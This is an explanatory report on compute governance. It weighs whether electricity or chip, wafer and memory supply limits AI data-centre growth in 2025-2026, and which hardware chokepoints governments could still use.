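# Compute governance if electricity no longer limits AI: which controls would still work

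## What compute governance is and where electricity comes in

Compute governance is the use of computing hardware to influence who builds and runs which AI systems. Researchers measure compute, or computing power, either in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. A government practises compute governance when it refuses a licence to export AI chips, requires a company to report a very large computation, or buys chips for university researchers.

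People want compute governance for different and sometimes opposite ends. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to be able to use chip controls to halt the development of the most capable AI. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, want democracies to keep most of the world's AI data centres within their borders. Both plans rely on the fact that frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, needs a lot of specialised hardware.

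AI also needs electricity, which was the most common limit on new AI data centres in 2024 and 2025. An input that limits total output is called a binding constraint. While power is the binding constraint, extra chips don't increase output because there is no power to run them. If power became plentiful, something else would become the limit. Governments could use that limit to control AI only if it were also a chokepoint, which is an input that AI needs, that few parties supply, and that those parties can withhold. A lever is a rule or action that exploits a chokepoint, such as an export licence.

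### From lithography machine to data centre

The chips in OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, one of the world's largest AI data centres, start as blank silicon discs called wafers. A lithography machine prints circuit patterns on the wafer with light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print coarser features and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print finer ones. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. Chip factories, called fabs, house these machines along with hundreds of other tools. Taiwan's TSMC runs the fabs that make around 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips, according to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. BlueDot also lists the Japanese companies Tokyo Electron, SCREEN and Advantest among the important toolmakers.

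TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design. Nvidia designed the processors at Abilene, which are AI chips, built for training or running AI models. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* tracks five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that together account for the large majority of the world's AI compute.

AI processors need fast access to data, so they use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is ordinary working memory (DRAM) stacked in layers and mounted right beside the processor. A separate manufacturing step, advanced packaging, joins the processor dies and the HBM into one finished chip. CEPA's *Compute AI Bubble or Bottleneck* describes tight supply in 2026 in fabs, packaging and HBM, as well as in power generation and grid connections. Electricity is therefore only one of several shortages, and if it stopped limiting AI, governments could look to fabs, packaging or HBM as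 the next constraint.

Finished chips go into servers, which are stacked in racks inside data center buildings. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Abilene has computing power equal to 1,019,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The H100 dates from 2022 and serves as a common unit, the "H100-equivalent", because each newer chip does the work of several H100s. The site itself uses Nvidia B200s and B300s. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. This split between owner and user is normal in the industry, and any reporting rule has to account for it. The site's capital cost is about $31.2 billion.

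A site's size is usually measured by the power it can draw, in megawatts or gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 megawatts), because that determines the number of chips. Abilene's computers can draw 824 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. A liquid coolant runs through metal plates against the chips and transfers the heat to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. According to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, less than half of an AI data centre's power reaches the chips, and cooling uses a significant part of the rest.

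The first chips arrived at the site in June 2025. By December, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, it was running about 100,000 of them on a little over 200 megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) put the site's power at 421 megawatts in March 2026, and the figure had nearly doubled again by November.

### Training and running, stock and flow

A data centre like Abilene handles both training, in which a model learns from data, and inference, in which the finished model runs. A recent frontier training run takes around 10^26 operations by Ostrovsky's figures. A single chatbot answer takes something like 10^14, so one training run uses about as much computation as a trillion answers. Companies also use several times as much computation on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run.

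A single training run takes far more computing than a single answer, but training may well take less in total because there are so many answers. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* cites estimates that inference takes as much as 80 to 90 per cent of AI computing. Figures in that range go back at least to 2021, when they described everything a cloud company's machines did, including search and translation, so they are a weak guide to how a frontier laboratory divides its chips between training and inference today.

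Training is far easier to regulate than inference, because a training run is one huge job, traditionally at one site, while a copy of a trained model can run on a few dozen chips, perhaps fewer, almost anywhere. Some rules therefore use a training compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which they apply. The European Union's AI Act places its strictest reporting duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a United States executive order of 2023, since repealed, set its threshold at 10^26. These thresholds become outdated quickly. Abilene's peak speed is about 2 × 10^21 operations a second at low (8-bit) precision. At 30 per cent of that, a typical allowance for real workloads, the site could perform 10^26 operations in two days.

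A second distinction is between the stock of chips already in place and the flow of new chips made each year. Controls on the flow don't affect installed chips, so they become weaker as growth in the stock slows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that the stock tripled during that year. Stopping all deliveries at the start of 2025 would therefore have left the world with a third of the compute it actually had at the end of the year. If the stock had grown by only 50%, the same stop would have left it with two-thirds.

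Not all the chips sold were running. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI bases those lags on installation times, not power shortages. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect that as operators commit to fixed delivery schedules, delays could leave chips in warehouses with nowhere to plug them in. Where that happens, plentiful electricity would allow a one-time increase in operating compute without any new chips being made.

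### Why compute and not data, algorithms or people

The standard case for governing AI through hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. The paper argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern because of four properties.

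Compute is *detectable* because frontier AI takes thousands of chips in large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. It is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and while one user occupies it another cannot. Data and algorithms lack this property once they are public, since anyone can easily copy them. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute is *quantifiable* because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas nobody has a good unit for talent. Its supply chain is also *concentrated*. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and give no other input a "high" on any.

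The first three properties exist mostly because chips are physical objects and come in large numbers. Concentration depends on the market and could change, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. It makes the other three properties useful to a regulator, who can ask one company where its chips went instead of searching the world for them.

They argue that these properties would let a government do three things. It could gain *visibility* into who is developing advanced AI, through reports from cloud companies or an international register of chips. It could change the *allocation* of compute by subsidising researchers, denying chips to a rival, or, at the extreme, capping yearly production or buying up new chips and releasing them gradually. And it could improve *enforcement*, for instance by cutting off a cloud customer who breaks the rules, or by building chips that cannot join a large cluster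 without permission.

Some compute controls already exist, such as the restrictions the United States has placed on exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Much of the rest was admittedly speculative in 2024 and has advanced less than policy discussion suggests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that current policy instruments tend to rest on an undemonstrated assumption that hardware controls are technically feasible. Even the basic step of locating the chips is unfinished. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this step as the usual precondition for verifying anything else about them. This is why location verification, a technical check that a chip is in the country or at the site its owner claims, attracts so much interest.

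Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium, and the comparison is useful for showing how the two differ. Each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking have a single supplier, so on that count chips should be easier to control. But chips emit no radiation that border guards could detect. A trained model is also a file, so once someone publishes or steals it, others can run it without having owned the hardware that produced it.

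Another objection is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling. BlueDot Impact cites an Epoch AI estimate that it halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs a giant cluster today would need about a twentieth of that compute in three years. Sastry and colleagues answer that the frontier also advances, so the newest capabilities still appear first among a few owners of very large clusters. This is a good answer for people worried about the frontier, but it offers little to those worried about a fixed capability, such as help with designing a pathogen. Compute controls can only delay the spread of such a capability, and someone has to build defences in the meantime.

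### What electricity has done so far

Electricity is not one of the four properties, yet it has supported compute governance in several ways, mostly without anyone intending it.

Limited access to electricity slowed data-centre construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its life and found that each year of delay costs its owner about $550 million, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million. Developers will therefore pay a large premium for power they can have now, but grid-connection queues, permits and transmission lines hold them back. The median time from approval to running chips is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. These are rough estimates from public announcements, and they exclude the early planning stage. Still, two years of building time gave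 governments worried about the pace of AI a delay they did not have to legislate.

Electricity use also made large sites visible. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* singles out cooling equipment as the telltale sign of a large data centre. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans on satellite images, work out how much heat they can remove, and use that to infer the site's power and number of chips. Permits are another source of information. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found that air-quality permits for on-site generators often name the exact turbine models. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute.

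This visibility comes largely from heat, and a chip gives off the same heat whether power is scarce or abundant. A site with off-grid power, generated at the data centre instead of drawn from the public grid, doesn't show up in the utility's records, but its field of turbines or solar panels can be seen. Cheap electricity alone would not hide a gigawatt site, but it could make it affordable to build many smaller sites in unusual places, which are harder to find.

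Electricity also gives some influence over AI to people who otherwise have no role in AI policy. A grid operator decides who connects and when. Local authorities grant or refuse permits, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* survey reports that Lordstown, Ohio, where one site is planned, has banned future data centres. Because delay is so expensive, an official who can shorten it can ask for something in return. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest faster reviews for developers who use clean energy, invest in the grid or accept tax commitments. A government could ask for security standards or reports on computing use in the same way. Officials have less leverage once the developer can get power elsewhere just as fast.

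### Five questions for a possible chokepoint

If power stops being the limit, a government has to judge lithography machines, fabs, chips, sites, rocket launches, capital and skilled people as possible replacements. These are very different things, and the same five questions make them comparable:

1. Is the input scarce once power is plentiful?
2. Do few parties hold it, and can they withhold it?
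3. Can users substitute something else?
4. Can outsiders see and count who has how much?
5. How soon does denying it take effect, and how long does the effect last?

The questions about holders and about counting come from Sastry and colleagues. The first combines concentration with excludability, and the second combines detectability with quantifiability. This report adds the other three questions, which cover scarcity, substitution and timing. The 2024 paper touches on these subjects. For example, it notes that chipmakers might do without EUV but would be much less efficient, and that a country cut off from chips will try to smuggle them at first and build its own supply chain later. But it does not treat the three as separate properties, and an input can pass all four of the paper's tests while failing one of the added three.

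The scenario assumes that electricity is not scarce. Even in a shortage, though, electricity would make a poor chokepoint because it has so many suppliers. Data centres use about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*, and every country generates power, from a variety of sources. Supply can be concentrated locally, where a single utility may control the only connection for miles. It may also be concentrated further up the chain. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) finds that the supply chains for AI data centres' electrical equipment are vulnerable.

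Substitutes are plentiful too. A developer who cannot get a grid connection can burn gas on site, add solar panels and batteries, or build in another state or country. It can spread one training run over several sites linked by fibre-optic cable. It might even find room on the existing grid: Ostrovsky reports that if data centres could cut their yearly consumption by just 0.25 per cent, by partly shutting down at peak times, the American grid would recover 76 GW of spare capacity. (If that were easy, Ostrovsky adds, they would already be doing it.)

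Electricity is easier to observe, since meters measure it and large users are hard to miss. But it is an imperfect measure of compute. Abilene gets about 1,240 H100-equivalents from each megawatt. Huawei's site in Wuhu gets about 490, based on the figures in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* for November 2026. An inspector who knew only the two sites' power draw would misjudge their relative compute by a factor of about two and a half.

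Cutting the power to a running data centre stops it at once if it has no generators of its own. Refusing a grid connection to a new data centre only delays it until the developer finds another source of power, which can happen quickly. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. A company refused advanced chips has no similarly quick alternative, because a new fab takes years and many billions of dollars to build, and the EUV machines inside it took decades to develop.

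## Checking whether electricity has stopped being the limit

People who call electricity plentiful can mean that it is cheap, that data centres can have as much of it as they want, or that it is available when the chips arrive. A country can have one of these without the others. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has the electricity its data centres need but has trouble getting it to them. For compute governance, what matters is whether the power is available when the chips arrive, because a ban on further deliveries has little effect on a company that cannot switch on the chips it already has.

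### Why free electricity would change little

A data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (1 GW × 8,760 hours). At $70 per megawatt-hour, that costs about $0.6 billion a year, or roughly $3 billion over five years. Building and equipping the site costs something like $50 billion, though Abilene's cost is about $38 billion per gigawatt. Five years of electricity add 6 to 8 per cent to the capital cost. If a government supplied the power free, an AI company would save about as much as it would from a modest discount on its chips.

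Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reached a similar figure in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He put the full cost of owning an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years and estimated that doubling the price of power would raise it to $1.50, which makes electricity about 7 per cent of the total. He had also seen AI laboratories sign two- to three-year contracts for the same chip at up to $2.40 an hour, so an owner could easily absorb the extra ten cents.

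Delay costs far more than electricity. Patel puts the rent on a gigawatt of AI computing at roughly $10 billion a year, about sixteen times the electricity bill. An owner who waits a year for power doesn't lose all of that rent for good, but the chips age while newer ones come on the market. This is why developers will pay so much to generate their own power. By Patel's figures, a combined-cycle gas plant, which uses the turbine's exhaust heat to make more electricity, costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and a developer in a hurry might pay $3,500 per kilowatt for something less efficient. For a gigawatt, the extra $2 billion equals about ten weeks' rent.

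### The deciding question

If another gigawatt of finished, powered data centre became available tomorrow, and enough unused chips were sitting in warehouses to fill it, then sites or power were the limit. If the owner had to wait for Nvidia to supply the chips, then chips are the limit. At Abilene's ratio, the new gigawatt would need about 1.24 million H100-equivalents. Only unused chips count, because moving chips from another site would leave the world's total in use unchanged.

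Tunguz quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying in October 2025 that he might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Nadella explained that he had no "warm shells", which are finished buildings with power and cooling connected but no servers yet. A lack of transformers, electricians or permits can cause a shortage of warm shells even where power stations have spare capacity.

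Outsiders can't count idle chips directly, so they have to rely on indirect signs.

| Indicator | If chips are the limit | If power is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rental price of AI chips | High for old models as well as new ones | High for efficient chips; old ones lose ground because they waste scarce power |
| Use of advanced fabs | At or near full capacity | Full at first, then falling as buyers postpone orders |
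| Chips waiting for a site | Few | Many, and growing |
| Queues for turbines and grid connections | Short or shrinking | Long or growing |
| Premium paid for off-grid power | Small | Large |

Any one of these can mislead. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. That would push up chip rents whichever input was short. Fabs can run at full capacity while their output goes into storage. Long turbine queues partly reflect plans for later years. Patel says a large part of Google's 2026 capital spending goes on deposits for turbines due in 2028 and 2029. Full fabs and few idle chips together are much better evidence that chips are the limit.

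Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI data centres had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025 also can't show whether electricity has stopped being the limit. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, cooling and other overheads. The result is the power those chips would need if they were all running, including any that had not yet been installed.

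### Evidence that chips became the limit in 2026

In March 2025 *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Many people in the industry agreed. In May 2026 another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, concluded that the tightest limit was shifting to chip production. Its *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) collects statements from buyers and sellers. C. C. Wei, the head of TSMC, told investors in January that "the bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption". In February OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was chips again. In March OpenAI's Brad Lightcap named memory as the bottleneck and said it had been power in the past.

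Some of these speakers have something to gain from a chip shortage. Chipmakers can charge more during one, and it helps CNAS argue for tighter controls on exports to China. But market data also suggest that chips are scarce. According to CNAS, utilisation of TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make the newest AI chips, rose from about 70 per cent in early 2025 to around 100 per cent by the end of the year, partly because TSMC postponed maintenance. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity and didn't get it. The H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than it had several years earlier, even though much better chips were on sale.

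Perhaps the best evidence is that Meta decided to keep some older data centres running longer because it couldn't get new servers fast enough, as CNAS reports. A company short of power would have good reason to replace old machines with ones that do more computing per watt.

Some analysts had doubted the power shortage even earlier. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists a December 2025 newsletter in which Anson Ho and colleagues argued that American power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Patel makes a detailed case for the same view. Only three companies make combined-cycle turbines, but more than sixteen make gas-powered generating equipment, and their supply chains are far simpler than those for chips. Buyers can also afford inefficient equipment. This argument is about what the industry can build over several years, so there could still be a serious shortage in any one of them.

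### Evidence that power is still the limit

The main evidence that electricity is still the limit comes from the investment bank Morgan Stanley. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026) reports that the bank expects American data centre developers to be 32 GW short of power by 2028, about 34 per cent of what they need. That estimate already includes the gas turbines, fuel cells and nuclear power they might use to get around the grid. The gap could grow to about 72 GW by 2029.

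The bank compares this gap with its own forecast of chip sales. The shortfall is about a third of the power that the chips sold would need, according to *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, Bu Shuqing's summary for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn of a column by Bloomberg's Chris Bryant. If the forecast is right, the answer to the deciding question for 2028 is that chips would already be available to use a new gigawatt of power.

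The forecast is unstable, though. In November 2025, Morgan Stanley expected a shortfall of 44 GW through 2028 before workarounds such as on-site gas, and about 13 GW after them (*Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power*, 2025). Its forecast before workarounds was 49 GW in February 2026 (*Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck*, 2026) and 38 GW when Fortune (2026) reported it in August. By October, the forecast after workarounds had risen to 32 GW, more than double the November figure.

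Expected demand also changed a lot. Anthropic estimated in July 2025 that the American AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028. Morgan Stanley's February forecast for American data centres was 74 GW, and its October forecast implies about 95 GW. The gap is the difference between two large, uncertain numbers, so a small error in either changes it a lot. If developers needed 10 per cent less power than the bank expects, for example because fewer chips arrived, the gap would shrink by nearly a third.

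Data on unbuilt projects also suggest that developers are struggling to build data centres. The research firm Currence, cited in Bryant's column, found that developers had not broken ground on half of the large data centres announced in 2026. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, had contracts for 8.8 GW of computing capacity, mostly for OpenAI, but very little of it was under construction and none was operating. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the New York University research institute DRI, says that nearly half of the 12 GW planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, and attributes this to a shortage of electrical equipment.

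These figures don't isolate the effect of electricity. Bryant also mentions permits, local opposition, labour and cautious lenders, and first-time developers account for nearly half the capacity in the American pipeline. According to his column, AI companies own almost $350 billion of assets they do not yet use, but that total doesn't measure idle chips because it can include half-finished buildings. The large cloud companies usually buy servers only months before a site opens and are reluctant to stockpile them.

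Warnings from the chip sellers are stronger evidence, because they have no obvious reason to tell investors that customers can't plug their chips in. Li Jia, also writing for Wallstreetcn, summarises the same Morgan Stanley research in *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”* and reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Broadcom's Hock Tan have both recently described power as harder to arrange than chips or memory. Nvidia has also given a $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's leases with SB Energy, which suggests that it worries about having enough places to put its processors.

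### How both can be true

CNAS compares the computing that AI companies want with the chips that fabs can deliver, while Morgan Stanley compares the chips with the sites that can power them. Suppose AI companies want 130 units of computing, fabs deliver chips for 100, and powered sites can hold 66. Buyers will be right that there are too few chips to meet demand, but power is the binding constraint, because any additional chips would sit unused with those already in storage.

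The forecasts also cover different dates. CNAS describes 2026 and roughly the year after. TSMC's head expects chip supply to meet demand in 2027, and if he is right, far more chips will arrive just as Morgan Stanley expects sites to run out. The bank added in November 2026 that about 5 GW of American data center capacity would slip to 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026).

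Each shortage also helps cause the next one. CNAS points out that companies order fewer chips when they expect to lack power, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand and leaves chips scarce when the power comes. Morgan Stanley expects customers with hardware they can't switch on to delay deliveries or cancel orders. This fits Altman's remark that the bottleneck goes back and forth.

Companies also differ in what limits them. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, and a few months later OpenAI said its limit had moved from power to chips. More chips from TSMC would not open Oracle's 1.3 GW site in Wisconsin sooner. Li reports that the site may not get full power until October 2028, or even spring 2029, because the approval process for its transmission line has restarted.

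Whether electricity is the limit also depends on location. NYU DRI reports that AEP Ohio, a utility, has paused all new data-centre connections, while Patel thinks developers can avoid much of the red tape in rural Texas. Morgan Stanley has cut its forecast of America's share of the world's computing from 60 to 55 per cent as developers look abroad, although slow permits in Europe and political risk in the Middle East limit how much can move. China, by contrast, has spare power but too few chips.

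The evidence up to December 2026 therefore doesn't show that electricity has generally stopped limiting AI. Chips were probably the tighter limit in early 2026, but electricity was becoming the limit again at many American sites by the autumn. Whether a chip control will have an immediate effect depends on the company, region and year.

### Routes to plentiful power on the ground

Developers who can't wait for the grid mostly turn to gas. *The Great Power Up*, by the American law firm Foley & Lardner, gives lead times of two to four years for large turbines and one to three years for reciprocating (piston) engines. Developers who can get smaller turbines can move much faster, as xAI did when it opened its site in 122 days. Patel also lists converted aircraft engines, ship engines and fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it.

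Estimates of how much this will add vary widely. Patel counts hundreds of gigawatts of orders for data centres and expects about half of new capacity to run on its own power by the end of the decade. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter on a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), says that developers have proposed 70 GW of on-site power but are building only 5.6 GW. Morgan Stanley's base case is about 25 GW over 2026 to 2028, made up of 19 GW of turbines and engines and 6 GW of fuel cells. Buyers can cancel orders, so the amount under construction is the safer guide to the next year or two.

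On-site generation also has technical problems. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the load from AI servers repeatedly swings by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. A site without a grid connection has to smooth those swings itself, for example with batteries. Skilled labour is another limit. Li cites a CSIS estimate that the existing American workforce can install only about 10 to 20 GW of gas generation a year, and that the country needs more than 140,000 additional skilled tradespeople by 2030.

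Solar panels with batteries avoid the turbine queue and need no fuel. But if the panels average a quarter of their rated output, supplying a constant 1 GW takes at least 4 GW of panels, plus batteries for the night and some backup for cloudy spells. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a rapid expansion of either gas or solar power would take three to five years from the decision to build.

A flexible grid connection could be quicker, because much of the power already exists. Grid operators keep enough capacity for the hottest days of summer, and a good part of it goes unused for the rest of the year. A data centre could connect sooner if it agreed to cut its use at those peaks, or if batteries and reserve plants covered them. Patel thinks this could free about 20 per cent of the American grid, or roughly 200 GW. The 76 GW that Ostrovsky reports comes from *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a Duke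 University study by Tyler Norris and colleagues. This lower figure depends only on data centres cutting back slightly. Patel's also depends on someone paying for the batteries or reserve plants, and he admits that the regulation would be difficult.

The lead time for a flexible connection depends mainly on rules and equipment. Ordinary connections take five to seven years in some regions, according to Fortune. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told six regional grid operators to justify their rules for connecting large users or propose new ones, with answers due in November. Data centres also need transformers. Foley & Lardner puts the wait for large ones at one to three years, and NYU DRI puts it at four or five. Long's *摩根士丹利：电力短缺正成为AI的核心瓶颈* cites Morgan Stanley's figure of 128 weeks, up from 12 to 16 before the pandemic. Former Bitcoin mines are attractive because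 they already have a connection, and Morgan Stanley recommends converting them.

Nuclear power takes the longest to get, unless a developer buys it from a plant that is already running, which adds nothing to the total supply. OraCore, a technology news site, gives 2027 as the earliest date for the Three Mile Island reactor that Microsoft wants restarted, and 2030 for the first of Google's new reactors from Kairos. Developers have signed contracts for 45 GW of small reactors, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, but most of that power is unlikely to arrive before the 2030s.

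More efficient chips also get more computing from the same power. Epoch AI finds that AI hardware becomes about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. Owners can upgrade quickly because new chips can go in existing buildings, and BloombergNEF suggests doing this while new sites are delayed. But this works only while new chips are available.

Efficiency also hasn't kept up with growth. The stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. Even if every chip had become 40 per cent more efficient, the power needed would have more than doubled. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* finds that the power used per AI task is falling at an unprecedented rate, but still projects that AI-focused data centres will use three times as much electricity by 2030.

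### How a 2024 ranking has fared

In 2024, Epoch AI studied how large a single training run could be in 2030 if training compute kept growing about fourfold a year. It estimated separate ceilings for power, chips, data and latency (the unavoidable delays as calculations pass through a model one after another). It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be possible. It expected power to become the limit first, followed by chip manufacturing.

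That order was right for 2024 and 2025, and chips did come next. But the study ranked the limits on one training run in 2030, while the shortages of 2026 affect all the computing companies want, including what they need to serve customers. Its ranking is therefore less useful for tracking how the main limit shifts between electricity and chips from year to year.

The study also expected a slower build-out. Its central projection left about 30 GW for AI data centres in the United States by 2030. The chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 needed about that much. Patel says that more than 70 per cent of AI data centres are in America, which would put the American share above 20 GW. In March 2026 he expected roughly 20 GW more during the year. Even if half of that came late, the United States would reach the study's 2030 figure about four years early.

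## Calculating what would limit the build-out next

How much AI capacity companies can add in a year depends on which input runs out first. An analyst can work out a ceiling for each input, in gigawatts a year:

ceiling = yearly supply × AI's share of it ÷ amount needed per gigawatt

The input with the lowest ceiling limits the build-out. To find what would limit it if electricity became plentiful, the analyst removes the ceiling for power and looks for the lowest one left.

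What would limit the build-out next depends on how far ahead one looks, because some inputs take much longer to expand than others. Patel says Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, but that a chip factory takes two to three years to build. CNAS puts the time for a chip factory at two to four years.

The gap between limits also matters to governments. If fabs can make chips for 40 GW a year and the world's lithography machines could support 100 GW, a government would have to remove more than 60 per cent of the machines' capacity before chip output fell.

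Epoch AI used this method in its 2024 study of training runs, and its results show how uncertain the ceilings are. It estimated that between 20 million and 400 million H100-equivalents would be available for training in 2030. The power supply would allow runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 operations, and the chip supply would allow 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. These ranges overlap so much that Epoch could conclude little more than which limit was more likely to come first.

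### What a gigawatt of chips takes

Patel said in March 2026 that building one gigawatt of systems using Rubin, the generation of Nvidia chips due late that year, takes about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from its older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. The gigawatt covers only the power the servers draw. Cooling and electrical losses add another 20 to 30 per cent.

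A lithography machine prints one layer of a chip at a time, so each wafer passes through many times. A 3-nanometre wafer has about 70 printed layers, of which about 20 need EUV. The 55,000 3-nanometre wafers needed per gigawatt therefore require 1.1 million EUV exposures. Patel says the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. That leaves 900,000 exposures for 176,000 wafers, or about five each, which is consistent with memory production relying less on EUV.

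He assumes that an EUV machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time:

75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 exposures a year

2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 ≈ 3.4 machines

Patel rounds this up to 3.5 machines per gigawatt. They cost about $1.2 billion, a small fraction of the data centre's $50 billion.

The arithmetic is sound, but the wafer count is harder to confirm. Patel says that AI chips draw about one watt per square millimetre, so a gigawatt of processors would cover a billion square millimetres. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so roughly 14,000 wafers would be enough, rather than 55,000. Defective chips and wasted wafer edges account for some of the difference, as do the CPUs and networking chips that Nvidia also makes at 3 nanometres, but Patel doesn't say how much each contributes. If a gigawatt takes fewer than 55,000 wafers,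 the ceilings below are too low.

Patel's company, SemiAnalysis, sells this kind of data, so he benefits when investors think chip supply is important and hard to track. His figures for EUV machines are easier to check because ASML publishes its plans.

### One year ahead: wafers and memory

TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 3-nanometre wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). That is 1.9 to 2.1 million a year, enough for 35 to 38 GW if every wafer went into Rubin systems. But phones and ordinary computer processors use the same lines. Nvidia would have around 70 per cent of the capacity by 2027, according to SemiAnalysis figures quoted in the Patel interview, enough for 24 to 27 GW. Google's and Amazon's newest AI chips also use the 3-nanometre process, and older AI chips made on other lines add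 to the total.

Lithography machines limit the build-out much less in the short run. Patel counted 250 to 300 EUV machines in the world in March. With 2026's deliveries, there should be about 340 at the start of 2027, enough for 97 GW a year if all of them were used for AI. Next year's output will therefore depend mainly on how many wafers the existing factories can process.

TSMC has been short of capacity for at least a year. In November 2025 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said demand was about three times what the company could produce, according to CNAS. Customers have filled the 3-nanometre lines and booked the newer 2-nanometre lines through 2028. They also booked a fourth factory in Arizona before construction started. The 2-nanometre lines were making only phone chips when Patel spoke, but they matter for AI because Apple's move to them frees 3-nanometre capacity.

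The shortage continued through 2026. Chen reported in September that both processes were still in short supply (*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, 2026). On 4 December, at a groundbreaking in Phoenix, Wei told customers that he had no more chips to offer (ETTV America, *台積電鳳凰城P5動土！魏哲家：AI旺產能真的不夠*, 2026). His spring forecast that supply would meet demand in 2027 now looks optimistic.

TSMC planned capital spending of $52 billion to $56 billion for 2026, according to CEPA, and had raised the plan to $60 billion to $64 billion by October, according to *台积电法说会* (Zhang Yaqi, 2026). Wei said the company had nearly 25 construction projects under way. But a second Arizona factory won't start 3-nanometre production until the third quarter of 2027, and an additional one in Tainan, Taiwan, won't start until the first half of 2028, so they can't help AI companies much in the next twelve months.

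Memory is just as tight. If TSMC's 3-nanometre lines made only Rubin chips, memory companies would have to supply about 500,000 DRAM wafers a month. HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so the area needed for a phone's 12 gigabytes yields only 3 or 4 gigabytes of HBM. Each new generation of AI chip also uses more HBM. According to CNAS, some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 per cent in 2025, and prices for flash memory, used for storage, rose by more than 300 per cent.

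The three main memory companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, can't respond quickly to the shortage because they cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money on memory. Patel expects no significant new factories until late 2027 or 2028. Until then, the companies are increasing output at existing sites, and Micron has bought a factory from a Taiwanese maker of older chips. The head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030.

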